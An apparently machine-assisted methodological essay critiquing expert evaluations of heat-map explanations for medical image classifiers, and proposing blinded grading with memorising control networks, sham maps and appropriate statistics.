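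The network could also be using two features, either of which is enough for a high score. Suppose a collapsed lung and a chest drain each give a score of 0.9, and the network takes the larger value. The score then stays at 0.9 unless both are covered. The experimenter should therefore cover the lesion alone, then the area the map marks alone, then both together.

Neither overlap nor covering can show whether the other feature is a valid sign or a shortcut. A clinician has to judge whether the feature is part of the disease, as with the fovea, and the classifier has to work on patients without the suspected shortcut. To test whether the map would reveal a shortcut, the experimenter can train a control network to rely on a planted one, such as the hospital tag that Adebayo and colleagues used. If the control's maps mark the lungs but not the tag, high overlap with lung disease can't rule out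 a shortcut in the real classifier.

Random-weight and memorising networks help interpret high overlap. If maps from the classifier have an average IoU of 0.30 with the experts' outlines and maps from a memorising network have 0.28, nearly all the overlap comes from something other than learning to recognise the disease. In practice, some of the maps Arun and colleagues made located pneumonia better when the network had random weights than when it had trained ones.

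Sham maps test simpler explanations for a heat map's score. An edge drawing tests whether marking sharp borders is enough to score as well, and a fixed patch or the average outline from other patients tests whether marking the usual location is enough. Each sham map should mark the same share of the image as the real map, because IoU depends on the marked area. An enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place. If it fills 20% of the X-ray, a fixed patch that contains all of it and fills 30% has an IoU of 0.67, close to the 0.720 that Saporta and colleagues' benchmark radiologists achieved for enlarged hearts. The same patch would score close to zero on a small nodule, which can be anywhere in the lungs. An IoU of 0.3 on nodules can therefore be better evidence for a map than 0.6 on enlarged hearts, provided that an edge drawing doesn't do equally well.

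## Experts grading heat maps and altered images

Experts who see the heat map can judge whether it marks a relevant feature and fits the predicted diagnosis, as well as whether it overlaps with a lesion. The meaning of their ratings depends on what the researchers hide from them and provide for comparison.

### High ratings with nothing to compare

Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, combined three networks to sort images of single white blood cells into nine types, and averaged the networks' Grad-CAM maps. Three haematopathologists, who diagnose blood diseases using a microscope, rated 150 averaged maps, 50 each, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They saw the cell, the map, the predicted type and the model's confidence, but not the true type.

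| Statement | Mean rating | Ratings of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The map focuses on diagnostically relevant regions | 4.3 | 86% |
| The highlighted regions are clinically meaningful | 4.1 | 82% |
| The map increases my trust in the prediction | 3.8 | 68% |
| The map gives enough information for a diagnosis | 3.6 | 62% |
| The map is useful overall | 4.0 | 78% |

Every mean score was above 3.5, the level the researchers had set in advance as acceptable. But all the maps came from the same model and method, with no control model or sham map, so we don't know what a meaningless map would have scored. Each image is cropped around one cell, so a blurred spot in the middle would also have marked that cell. On average, 95.1% of a map's total fell inside the cell, but this is less impressive the more of the image the cell fills.

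Almost any position inside the cell could also count as relevant. For lymphoblasts, immature cells typical of one kind of leukaemia, 75% of the map's total fell on the nucleus. For myeloblasts, typical of another kind, 67% fell on the cytoplasm around the nucleus. Mehmood and colleagues interpret both results as matching what pathologists look for, but a pathologist could probably have justified the opposite results too.

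No two raters saw the same image, so the study can't measure agreement between them. If the three raters' average scores were 5, 4 and 3, for example, the one who averaged 5 might have received better maps or might be more generous. If all three had rated the same ten images plus 40 different ones each, the study would still have covered 130 images.

After finishing their ratings, the haematopathologists learned the true cell types and said whether the maps had changed their trust in the predictions. They reported more trust for 130 images, no change for 18 and less for 2. The paper also reports that the maps lowered trust in 9 of the 15 wrong predictions, which contradicts the total of 2. Even a consistent figure would be hard to interpret, because a haematopathologist may recognise a wrong prediction from the cell alone, and nobody rated the predictions without maps.

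### A top-rated map that ignores the diagnosis

Expert ratings are more informative when they compare several methods. *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a transformer that classifies cross-sectional scans of the retina as normal or as one of five diseases. The transformer was 91.8% accurate on scans from an outside clinic.

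An ophthalmologist and an AI specialist first screened 12 methods and variants, scoring 100 maps from each on a scale of 0 to 4. They gave lower scores to maps that had colour artefacts, highlighted the background or spread over large areas. The AI specialist belonged to the research team, and the screening had no formal blinding. The two reviewers' average scores put the methods in a similar order (rank correlation 0.755), but they may still have disagreed on individual maps.

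Three methods went on to the second phase: Grad-CAM++, the researchers' own method TRAST, and CGFM, which combines a Grad-CAM map with one similar to TRAST's. Twenty-one ophthalmologists saw ten scans, each with all three maps. They rated how well the highlighted regions fitted the network's diagnosis, again from 0 to 4. The researchers randomised the order of the maps and did not tell the ophthalmologists that one of the methods was new.

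| Method | Screening mean | Ophthalmologists' mean | Ophthalmologists' ratings of 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAST | 3.32 | 2.49 | 61.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3.04 | 1.67 | 24.3% |
| CGFM | 3.04 or 3.20, depending on the variant | 1.41 | 20.5% |

The ophthalmologists agreed moderately on the order of the three methods. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all raters rank the methods identically and 0 if there is no overall agreement, was 0.34. Four of the ophthalmologists also rated 20 more scans, and their average scores put the methods in the same order.

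TRAST's success is awkward because the method doesn't use the diagnosis. The transformer describes each patch of the scan with a list of numbers, $t_i$. TRAST compares this description with the average description of the whole scan, $\bar t$, and gives high scores to the patches that differ most:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{t_i \cdot \bar t}{\lVert t_i\rVert\,\lVert \bar t\rVert}.$$

It then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and combines maps from early and late stages of the network. Suppose three patches have the description (1, 0) and a fourth has (0, 1). The average is (0.75, 0.25), so the first three patches each score 0.05 and the fourth scores 0.68. After rescaling, these scores become 0 and 1.

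This calculation doesn't use the score for any particular disease. For a given scan and network, the map would be the same whether it was meant to explain "macular hole" or "drusen" (deposits under the retina). The ophthalmologists may have found that it fitted the diagnosis because a lesion is often the most unusual part of a diseased retina. None of the 30 scans they rated showed a normal retina, which would have had no lesion to mark.

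The screening phase could also remove a faithful method, because a map that correctly showed the network relying on the background would receive a low score. The clinicians in the second phase would then see only maps that did not show this reliance. Maliagkani and colleagues say that their ratings measure plausibility, and that smoother maps may look more convincing without being more faithful.

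### How confirmation bias affects the grades

*Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023) tested five visual explanation methods on 100 skin lesions that a network had correctly classified as melanoma. Two dermatologists, who also co-wrote the paper, first graded each plain image from 0 to 2 for three signs of melanoma: asymmetry, irregular borders and varied colour. They then graded the maps from the five methods, each shown with its lesion. The names of the methods were hidden to try to limit confirmation bias, the tendency to disregard information that conflicts with what one already believes.

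For asymmetry and borders, the researchers compared the grade for the lesion with the grade for the map. Equal grades counted as total agreement, a difference of 1 as partial agreement and a difference of 2 as no agreement. The table combines the published counts for these two signs. The last row shows the agreement expected if both sets of grades were random and all three grades were equally common.

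| Method | Total agreement | Partial agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 46.4% | 44.1% | 9.5% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 44.9% | 43.8% | 11.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 42.8% | 49.5% | 7.7% |
| Score-CAM | 37.4% | 46.2% | 16.4% |
| Eigen-CAM | 29.2% | 51.3% | 19.5% |
| Random grades | 33.3% | 44.4% | 22.2% |

The paper's main result is the sum of total and partial agreement over all three signs, which is 93.6% for Grad-CAM and 84.6% for Score-CAM. Even random grades for asymmetry and borders would give 77.8%. A method whose maps always received a grade of 1 would reach 100%, because 1 is at most one step from any other grade.

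Asymmetry is an especially weak test because the dermatologists graded whether the map itself was asymmetrical. A map that was irregular on the right could therefore agree perfectly with a lesion that was irregular on the left. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's agreement may be high only because melanomas and LIME maps are both usually asymmetrical.

For colour, the dermatologists judged directly how well the map matched the abnormal areas. Eigen-CAM had the highest total agreement, 37.5%, with disagreement in only 2% of cases. The paper's text gives Grad-CAM the highest agreement, 40%, but that is its average over all three signs, and its figure for colour is 34.5%. Eigen-CAM often placed a rectangle over most of the lesion, so it covered the abnormal colours along with other areas.

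Hiding the methods' names gave only limited protection against confirmation bias. The dermatologists had already graded the lesion, and every case was a melanoma, so they could look for reasons why the highlighted area might be suspicious. They could also have recognised some methods, such as LIME from its patches and Eigen-CAM from its rectangles.

The two dermatologists later ranked the methods by preference, with the methods' names visible. Both put Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in the top two places and LIME and Eigen-CAM in the bottom two. The only reported measure of their agreement covers their written comments on the methods, which showed 60% total and 40% partial agreement.

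An irregular border is a sign of melanoma, so a map that merely traces a lesion's edge can mislead dermatologists by looking like a medical explanation. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues mention this danger but did not include an edge drawing in their comparison. Hiding the method's name would not prevent the mistake, because dermatologists would be responding to the border itself.

The wording of a question can add to the bias. The haematopathologists rated statements such as "Seeing Grad-CAM increases my trust in the prediction", which encourage agreement. They also saw the predicted cell type before judging whether the map was relevant to it. Their answers would have been harder to influence if they had chosen the cell type from the map alone, although a map that shows the cell's shape could still reveal its type.

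### Blinded grading of stronger and weaker models

The closest any of these studies came to a control was comparing models trained on different amounts of data. In *Swarm learning for decentralized artificial intelligence in cancer histopathology*, Saldanha, Quirke and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict genetic changes in bowel cancer from tissue slides. In swarm learning, hospitals train a network together by exchanging its weights instead of their patients' images. The researchers compared three local models, each trained on data from one group of patients, with one model trained on the merged data and three versions of the swarm model.

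The explanations were the small image tiles that the models scored highest, not heat maps. A blinded expert, who was also an author, recorded whether each tile contained any of five patterns: immune cells within the tumour, mucus, poor differentiation (tumour cells that look little like normal tissue), clusters of immune cells resembling those in Crohn's disease, and signet ring cells. Only one expert graded the tiles, so the study could not measure agreement between experts.

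The expert graded 1,400 tiles. For each combination of model type, training set size and predicted class, the researchers took the top five tiles from each of the top five patients, 25 tiles in all. There were seven types of model, two training set sizes and four classes. The classes were BRAF (a gene linked to cancer) with a mutation, BRAF without a mutation, microsatellite instability (a result of faulty DNA repair), and no microsatellite instability.

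With 300 training patients per collection, the swarm models for BRAF mutations selected tiles with three of the patterns significantly more often than the local models did: immune cells within the tumour ($p$ = 0.019), poor differentiation ($p$ = 0.017) and signet ring cells ($p$ = 0.019). With all the patients, there was no significant difference for BRAF. For microsatellite instability, the only significant difference was in immune cells within the tumour, and only with all the patients ($p$ = 0.035).

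These results are suggestive but weak. Five patterns, two genetic changes and two training sizes make 20 comparisons, so about one would be significant by chance. None of the four significant results has $p$ below 0.0025, the threshold under a strict correction for 20 tests. The 25 tiles for each model and class came from only five patients, so they are not independent.

The grades did not always follow accuracy either. With all the patients, the best swarm model predicted BRAF mutations with an AUC of 0.774, compared with 0.707 to 0.736 for the local models, but the expert found no significant difference between the swarm model's tiles and the local models' tiles.

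Another comparison of top tiles shows that a poor explanation can be obvious. For the model trained on 300 patients from a mainly American collection, seven of the nine top tiles for BRAF mutations contained artefacts or mostly non-tumour tissue, so a tile clearly didn't need to show visible signs of cancer to score highly.

Using tiles avoids one problem with heat maps because the model's own score selects the tiles, so no separate explanation method can misidentify which ones scored highest. But the score doesn't show whether the model responded to a pattern such as mucus or to the tile's colour.

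### Altered images that look real

An altered image could in principle show what matters, because experts can compare it with the original and see what changed. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, made such counterfactual images for retinal photographs and cross-sectional scans. They used a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into a clean image in many small steps. The researchers partly covered a patient's image with noise, then let the model remove the noise while guiding the result towards a chosen class. In simplified form, each step is

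$$x_{\text{next}} = D(x) + a\,\nabla_x \log p(k \mid x) - \lambda\,\nabla_x d(x, x_0).$$

Here $D(x)$ is the slightly cleaner image that the diffusion model produces. The second term pushes the image towards what the classifier treats as class $k$. The third pulls it back towards the original image $x_0$, with a strength set by $\lambda$. The finished image therefore combines the general appearance of a retina, which the diffusion model has learned, with the features that the classifier associates with the class.

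To test realism, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, some of them authors, each answered 80 questions about photographs and 80 about scans. Each question showed two real images and one altered image, all of the same class, for up to 20 seconds, and the participants had to pick out the altered one. An older "sparse" method, which follows the gradients of classifiers without a diffusion model, produced half of the altered photographs.

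| Altered images | Graders | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, sparse method | Ophthalmologists | 90.4% |
| Photographs, sparse method | AI researchers | 80.6% |
| Photographs, diffusion | Both groups | 36.3% |
| Scans changed to normal, diffusion | Ophthalmologists | 66.7% |
| Any | Guessing | 33.3% |

The results for the sparse images show that the graders could recognise an artificial photograph, but their result for the diffusion photographs was close to guessing (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%). Healthy versions were somewhat easier to identify than diseased ones, possibly because the diffusion model smoothed the image or left traces of lesions.

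The altered scans were less convincing, and ophthalmologists spotted them at better than chance rates for all four classes (normal, drusen, abnormal blood vessel growth and diabetic swelling). Scans changed to normal were the easiest to spot, and those changed to show diabetic swelling were the hardest. AI researchers were significantly worse than ophthalmologists at spotting altered scans, probably because they knew less about these diseases.

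In a second test, five ophthalmologists decided whether 20 real and 20 altered photographs showed diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral. Half of each group was healthy. They were right for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the altered ones. An answer for an altered photograph counted as right if it matched the class that the researchers had aimed for. The paper plots results for individual graders but gives no measure of their agreement.

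Ilanchezian and colleagues conclude that the changes were clinically meaningful. Although the percentages are similar, altered photographs could still be harder or easier to grade than real ones. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.65, which, given 81% accuracy on real photographs, is consistent with accuracy of about 64% to 88% on altered ones. The researchers also used only altered photographs that more than five people had mistaken for real in the first test, so the result may not apply to less convincing ones.

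### Why a realistic change may not explain the classifier

Both tests leave out what the classifier used. Imagine a classifier that detects retinopathy only from a slight colour tint, which happens to be common in photographs of diseased eyes. The classifier pushes the image towards that tint. The diffusion model has learned that lesions often accompany the tint, so it adds lesions as well. Transferring each change separately to the original photograph would reveal the problem:

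| Photograph | Lesions | Tint | Classifier's answer | Ophthalmologist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | Healthy | Healthy |
| Altered | Yes | Yes | Diseased | Diseased |
| Only the lesions transferred | Yes | No | Healthy | Diseased |
| Only the tint transferred | No | Yes | Diseased | Healthy |

An ophthalmologist who sees only the first two photographs will agree with the classifier both times. The altered photograph may look real and show clear signs of disease, even though the lesions did not affect the classifier's answer.

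Ilanchezian and colleagues' results suggest that the diffusion model makes some of the changes itself. They compared an ordinary classifier with a robust one, trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to its input. When the ordinary classifier guided the process alone, the lesions it added to healthy photographs were hardly noticeable, but the diffusion model still removed lesions from diseased ones. This may be partly because noise hides small lesions and the model fills the gaps with normal-looking retina.

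The researchers combined the guidance from both classifiers to get clearer lesions. The ordinary classifier was more accurate, at 92.4% compared with 90.0%, so a clinic would probably want to use that one. The visible lesions in the final images therefore depend partly on a different classifier from the one whose decisions need explaining.

The number of lesions also depended on how strongly the process preserved the original image. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, the classifier already labeled 95.9% of the altered healthy photographs "diseased". Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.3 raised this to 100%, but it also produced more and sharper lesions. Because most photographs had changed label without the extra lesions, a viewer who counted them might greatly overestimate how much evidence of disease the classifier required.

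When the method changed diseased scans to normal, it often filled in the damaged tissue but did not restore the normal thickness of the retina. This mistake is obvious, but its cause can't be determined from the finished scan. The classifier may have ignored thickness and relied on texture, which would be a serious weakness, or the diffusion model may have been unable to make such a large change.

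Replacing one part of an image at a time gives more control. *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that swaps parts of the heart between real MRI scans. To explain a prediction of high blood pressure, a user can replace the muscle of the left ventricle and leave everything else unchanged. If the prediction changes, the replacement must have caused it. Two medical experts found the tool helpful for reasoning about the model, but they worried that the combined hearts might not be clinically plausible, because the parts of a real heart depend on one another. A visible join or a mismatch in size could also change the prediction, even if the classifier doesn't use muscle thickness.

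### The missing comparisons

None of these studies can fully separate explanations that reflect what a model has learned from those that merely look plausible. The study by Saldanha and colleagues comes closest because its blinded expert graded the output of models that had learned from different amounts of data. Each study lacks a comparison that would help:

| Study | Missing comparison | Meaning of an equally good result |
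|---|---|---|
| Mehmood and colleagues | Maps from networks trained on shuffled cell types, and a blurred spot centred on each cell | Marking the cell is enough for a high rating |
| Maliagkani and colleagues | TRAST maps from the pretrained network before it learned from retinal scans | Marking unusual patches is enough, without learning about retinal disease |
| Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues | Edge drawings, and maps made for other melanomas | The agreement comes from visible borders or from features common to most melanomas |
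| Saldanha and colleagues | Top tiles from models trained on shuffled genetic labels, and random tiles from the same patients | The patterns are common in these tumours whatever the model has learned |
| Ilanchezian and colleagues | Altered images guided by classifiers trained on shuffled labels | The diffusion model can supply the recognisable changes itself |
| Guo and colleagues | Swaps between scans with the same predicted label | The swap itself can change the prediction |

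For the retinal photographs, the researchers should analyse added and removed lesions separately. Guidance from a classifier trained on shuffled labels would not systematically push a healthy retina towards disease, so new lesions would probably be rare. Lesions might still disappear, because the diffusion model can replace them with healthy-looking tissue. If ophthalmologists graded those images as healthy as often as images guided by the real classifier, the removal of lesions would not be evidence that the real classifier had learned to recognise them.

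## An overfitted control combined with blinded grading

Having experts grade a control model's explanations alongside those of the model under study could supply most of the comparisons missing from the expert studies. Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web found no published study in which blinded experts graded explanations from both a sound model and an overfitted or memorising one. Expert grading of any kind is uncommon. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explanation methods in medical imaging, found human-centred validation in only 10 studies (8%). For ultrasound, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* counted 10 studies with expert or reader assessment and three that evaluated clinical usefulness.

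### The nearest published studies

The dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues had the right control, a network trained on random labels, but the participants were not experts and could see the wrong breeds the network predicted. The published significance tests also compare the three saliency methods within each model and do not compare the models with each other.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, solved the problem of visible predictions by keeping them constant. Crowd workers guessed people's ages from photographs, most of them with help from the same accurate network. Some also saw a heat map from that network, a second network or a random generator. The second network had learned a shortcut because the researchers made the background brightness depend on the person's age. The random maps were blobs near the edge of the photograph.

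| Map shown with the prediction | Mean error of the guesses | Mean rating of the explanations, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 years | Not applicable |
| From the network that made the prediction | 8.0 years | 5.37 |
| From the network with the shortcut | 8.5 years | 5.05 |
| Random blobs | 8.7 years | 4.71 |

The differences in error between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant. Random blobs that missed the face scored only 0.66 points lower than the real maps. Part of the reason may be that a single rating question covered both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A blob on a wall is easy to understand but unreasonable, so a participant could fairly give it a middling score.

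Two medical papers also come close to combining an overfitted control with blinded grading. *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer* trained a control on shuffled survival labels and surveyed experts, but its explanations highlight text in patient records rather than images, and it presents the survey as a separate assessment of the model's own highlighting. *Are deep learning classification results obtained on CT scans fair and interpretable?* compares heat maps from a "fair" lung nodule classifier with those from an "unfair" one whose high accuracy was misleading. The fair model's maps correlated better with the nodule's shape in five of six images, but no correlation was above 0.08. With correlations that low, a test of whether radiologists could tell the two models' maps apart would have been useful.

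### Training the models

If a hospital wants to test heat maps from a pneumonia classifier, the sound model and the memorising control should have the same architecture, starting weights, training images and settings, and differ only in their labels. The explanation method must also be the same. In *An explainable self-attention deep neural network for detecting mild cognitive impairment*, three experts scored two sets of heat maps side by side, but one set came from the researchers' own network and the other from VGG16 with Grad-CAM. A higher score for either set could be due to the network or the method.

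Memorising networks differ from one another, so the experimenter should train perhaps five pairs of sound and memorising networks, each pair with its own starting weights and shuffle of the labels. With 60 test images, each pair could supply the maps for 12 images.

Experts should grade maps from single networks. *Knowledge Distillation and Explainability Analysis for Lightweight Retinal Disease Classification* averages its maps over six training runs, which shows a model's typical behaviour well. Averaging could mislead in a comparison with memorising networks, because each memorising network may rely on different details. Their average map might be broad and faint while the sound networks' average stayed sharp, and experts would then be grading the effect of averaging.

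Before anyone grades a map, the experimenter should report each network's accuracy on the labels it was trained on and on new images. The memorising control should fit nearly all its shuffled labels and do no better than guessing on new patients. The precautions described earlier for rare diseases apply to this check. The experimenter can also add a network overfitted on true labels, but it is a weaker control because it may have learned real signs of pneumonia.

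Training a second sound network from different starting weights is also worthwhile. If the two are equally accurate but experts rate their maps 0.2 points apart, a 0.3-point gap between a sound network and a memorising one is unimpressive.

### Training images or held-out images

A network trained on shuffled labels memorises the label of each training image. If shuffling gave a healthy patient's X-ray the label "pneumonia", the network will predict pneumonia, and a faithful map will mark whatever details distinguish that X-ray from the others, such as the angle of a rib or a marker in the corner. Grading maps of training images therefore tests whether experts can tell signs of disease from details that only identify an image.

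The overfitted network has not learned an answer for a held-out X-ray, so its output is no better than a guess, and its map shows which of its features happened to respond. Grading these maps tests whether experts can tell, for a new patient, that the network does not recognise pneumonia. Hospitals face this problem, so the main result should come from held-out images. The sound model has probably memorised some of its training images too, so those images give a less clear comparison between the two models.

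Experts might succeed on one set of images and fail on the other. For example, the memorising network's maps could look wrong on training images because they mark a corner token, but plausible on new images because they spread over the chest. The experimenter can include both sets but should analyse them separately.

Both maps must also explain the same score. If each map explained its network's own prediction, the memorising network's map would explain "no pneumonia" about half the time. Explaining the pneumonia score every time avoids this, but Grad-CAM keeps only positive evidence, so its map may be almost blank when that score is low. The experimenter can address this by using only held-out pneumonia cases that both networks classify as pneumonia. If the sound network detects 90% of cases and the memorising one predicts pneumonia half the time regardless of the X-ray, about 45% of cases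 qualify, so the experimenter needs about 133 cases to get 60.

Nobody should choose among the qualifying cases by looking at the maps. The retinal study used the middle case in each class's file order, regardless of the predictions or how the maps looked. A random draw would also work.

### Matching colour and smoothness

Experts may prefer the sound model's maps because they are brighter or smoother, not because they mark better places. Display choices can matter to graders. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), a blinded radiologist graded 116 heat maps of chest X-rays from 1 to 5, then regraded 12 cases in a higher-contrast colour scheme after feedback about readability. In a comparison of models, any such change should happen before grading starts and apply to every map.

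It is harder to decide how to scale the maps. *When Explanations Lie: Stress-Testing Saliency Maps Before Clinical Deployment*, a tutorial for students of medical imaging, warns that scaling each map separately can make weak and strong explanations look equally intense. It recommends unscaled maps or a shared scale for numerical comparisons. For example, a sound network's map might have the values 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and a memorising network's map might have the values 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0. The second map looks almost blank on a shared scale, but the two maps look identical when each is scaled separately.

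In blinded grading, a shared colour scale could reveal which model made the map. If the aim is to compare what the maps mark, every map should contain the same amount of each colour. The experimenter can rank the pixels of each map and give the top 5% one colour, the next 10% another, and so on. The maps then differ only in where the colours fall. This makes a nearly blank map look as strong as the others, so the strength of the original maps should be reported separately. If strength alone distinguishes the two models, a computer can measure it without experts.

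Grad-CAM maps from the same layer of the same architecture have the same resolution. Gradient maps may need blurring. The experimenter can then compare how strongly neighbouring pixels correlate in each model's maps. Blurring the rougher set more would make the two sets equally smooth, but it could also smear a mark on a thin chest drain over the lung beside it. It would be sensible to have experts grade some unblurred maps too, to check whether blurring changes the result.

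The experimenter can test directly whether the matching worked by training a simple program to guess which model made each map. The program is given the map's colours, marked area and smoothness, but no information about location. If it does much better than chance, experts could be responding to the same cues.

### Sham maps and hidden checks

The simplest sham explanation is a map made for another patient. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used this kind of control for written explanations of a model's predictions, shuffling them so that every case received one written for a different case.

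| Explanation | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for another case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Explanations of the right case raised confidence compared with no explanation ($p$ = 0.002). Explanations of the wrong case raised it by nearly as much, although that result was just short of significance ($p$ = 0.051). The difference between the two was not significant ($p$ = 0.12), but a small difference may still exist.

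Shuffling works especially well for heat maps because the sham set contains the same maps as the sound set. The two sets can't differ in colour or smoothness, so any difference in ratings must come from how well each map fits its image. The mismatch will often be easy to see in ordinary photographs, since a map made for another picture may miss the object. It is likely to be harder to see in chest X-rays, because another patient's map will usually still cover the lungs. Edge drawings and fixed patches, described earlier, can serve as further shams.

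A study also needs some maps that should score well. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), two radiologists judged sets of three computer-generated chest X-rays, and in 12 of 96 assessments the researchers secretly replaced one with a real X-ray. A heat-map study could similarly include another expert's outline of the pneumonia, drawn in the same colours and at the same resolution as the model's maps. If graders give these outlines low marks, the instructions or the scale is faulty, and low marks for the model's maps are weak evidence that the maps are bad.

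Repeating some maps shows how consistent each expert is. Adebayo and colleagues repeated one question out of 22 as an attention check. Ten repeats per expert would give a rough measure of consistency.

### Hiding the source and setting the order

The graders should not see the network's name, accuracy, prediction or confidence, or the patient's recorded diagnosis. They should answer the same question about every map, such as "How well does the highlighted area mark signs of pneumonia?" An expert may still recognise pneumonia in the X-ray, but this affects all the maps of that X-ray equally.

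An expert who sees the same X-ray three times in a row will compare its maps and may work out what the study is about. *Interpreting vision and language generative models with semantic visual priors* avoided repeats by dividing both participants and images into two groups, so that each person saw every image once, with only one of two kinds of explanation. With 60 X-rays and three kinds of map, the same approach would give only 20 ratings per expert for each kind. Three sessions several weeks apart would give 60:

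| Session | X-rays 1–20 | X-rays 21–40 | X-rays 41–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound | Memorising | Another image's map |
| B | Memorising | Another image's map | Sound |
| C | Another image's map | Sound | Memorising |

The order is random within each session, and different experts start with different sessions. This kind of blinded mixing is practical. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), two trainee physicians read 128 images in random order. A quarter showed a lesion, a quarter had the lesion erased, a quarter had a random control edit away from the lesion, and a quarter had never contained a lesion. The control edits help show whether readers are reacting to the loss of the lesion or to the editing.

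The experimenter should publish the question and the planned analysis before grading begins. The ultrasound review recommends designing a reader study around the decision the explanation is meant to support. If the maps are meant to help a hospital reject bad classifiers, the main result should be the difference in ratings between the sound and memorising models on held-out images, not the sound model's average rating. The plan should also state how large a difference would matter and how to handle missing answers. In *CompDiff*, for example, 11 of the 288 image ratings lacked a usable score for how well the X-ray matched its description.

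### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Four experts each rate all three maps of every X-ray in a held-out set of 60, using a five-point scale.

| Map | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Sound model | 3.9 |
| Memorising model | 3.6 |
| Another image's map | 2.8 |

The sound model's map scores 3.9, compared with 3.6 for a map from a memorising network that can't recognise pneumonia and 2.8 for a sham map made for a different patient. Training on the true labels accounts for 0.3 points, about a quarter of the sound model's 1.1-point lead over the sham. The other 0.8 points come from things the memorising network can also do, such as responding to the outline of this patient's heart and lungs. A study without controls would report only the 3.9, which would seem like good evidence for the classifier.

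These subtractions treat every step on the scale as equal, although the step from 3 to 4 may mean more to an expert than the step from 4 to 5. Paired choices avoid this. The expert sees the sound and memorising models' maps of the same X-ray side by side, in random positions, and picks the better one. Suppose one expert picks the sound model for 39 of the 60 X-rays. If she were choosing at random, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

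$$p = 2\sum_{k=39}^{60}\binom{60}{k}\frac{1}{2^{60}} \approx 0.03.$$

Her choices are unlikely to be pure chance, but the 95% confidence interval for her rate of picking the sound model runs from about 52% to 76%, so she may be only slightly better than chance. 39 is also the lowest count that gives a $p$ below 0.05. If four experts all chose at random and independently, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one favouring one model this strongly, so a single expert's result shouldn't be picked out afterwards.

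Pooling the choices creates a different problem, because experts judging the same X-rays may not choose independently. If all four made identical choices, the total would be 156 out of 240, and a test that assumed independence would give a $p$ below 0.00001, even though the last three experts had added no information about these X-rays. *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization* (2020) asked crowd workers to choose between maps from two differently trained models and combined the ten choices for each image into one majority vote. This avoids counting the same image ten times, but it gives a six-to-four vote the same weight as a unanimous one.

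### How much the ratings can show

Ratings of the same map by different experts resemble each other, because some maps are simply better than others. If $k$ experts rate $m$ images and two experts' ratings of the same image have a correlation of $\rho$, the ratings carry about as much information about the mean as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 60 images, four experts and a correlation of 0.5, the 240 ratings of the sound model's maps are worth 240/2.5 = 96. Doubling the number of experts raises this only to 107, and no number of experts can raise it above 120. Doubling the number of images raises it to 192.

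Study planners can easily overlook the correlation between guesses by the same person. Chu and colleagues calculated that they needed 546 guesses per group to detect a difference of one year, and collected about 828 from about 83 people, or ten guesses each. Their calculation appears to treat all the guesses as independent. If guesses by the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, 828 guesses would provide about as much information as 436 independent ones.

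When comparing two models, the experimenter should subtract one model's rating from the other's for each expert and X-ray before averaging. This removes differences in how strict the experts are and how difficult the X-rays are. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, for example, clinicians' ratings of how well they understood a model depended significantly on the patient case. Chu and colleagues accounted for differences between participants and between images by giving each participant and each image its own adjustment in a regression.

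Those adjustments still assume that the sound model's advantage is the same for every expert and every image. It may not be. If the advantage varies between experts with variance $\sigma_E^2$, between images with variance $\sigma_I^2$, and otherwise with variance $\sigma_R^2$, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_E^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{mk}}.$$

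Suppose these variances are 0.04, 0.7 and 1.2 in the invented study. The standard error is then 0.16, and a rough 95% interval for the difference of 0.3 runs from −0.02 to 0.62. Ignoring the variation between experts would narrow the interval to 0.04 to 0.56, but that interval applies only to these four experts, and a hospital wants to know about radiologists in general. A fuller calculation would widen the first interval, because four experts are too few to estimate $\sigma_E^2$ well.

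| Experts | Images | Pairs of ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 240 | 0.163 |
| 4 | 240 | 960 | 0.119 |
| 8 | 120 | 960 | 0.110 |
| 16 | 60 | 960 | 0.124 |

For the same amount of grading, increasing both the number of experts and the number of images gives the best result here. With only four experts, the standard error can't fall below 0.10, however many images they grade.

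Researchers often report agreement between raters too, and the result depends on the measure they choose. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* had pairs of blinded medical experts rate models' written reasoning, and used an intraclass correlation, ICC(3,k), to measure agreement. ICC(3,k) measures the reliability of the raters' average, which is higher than that of a single rater. In the invented study, one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, but the average of four experts' ratings has a reliability of 4 × 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. A paper should say whether it reports reliability for a single rater or for the average.

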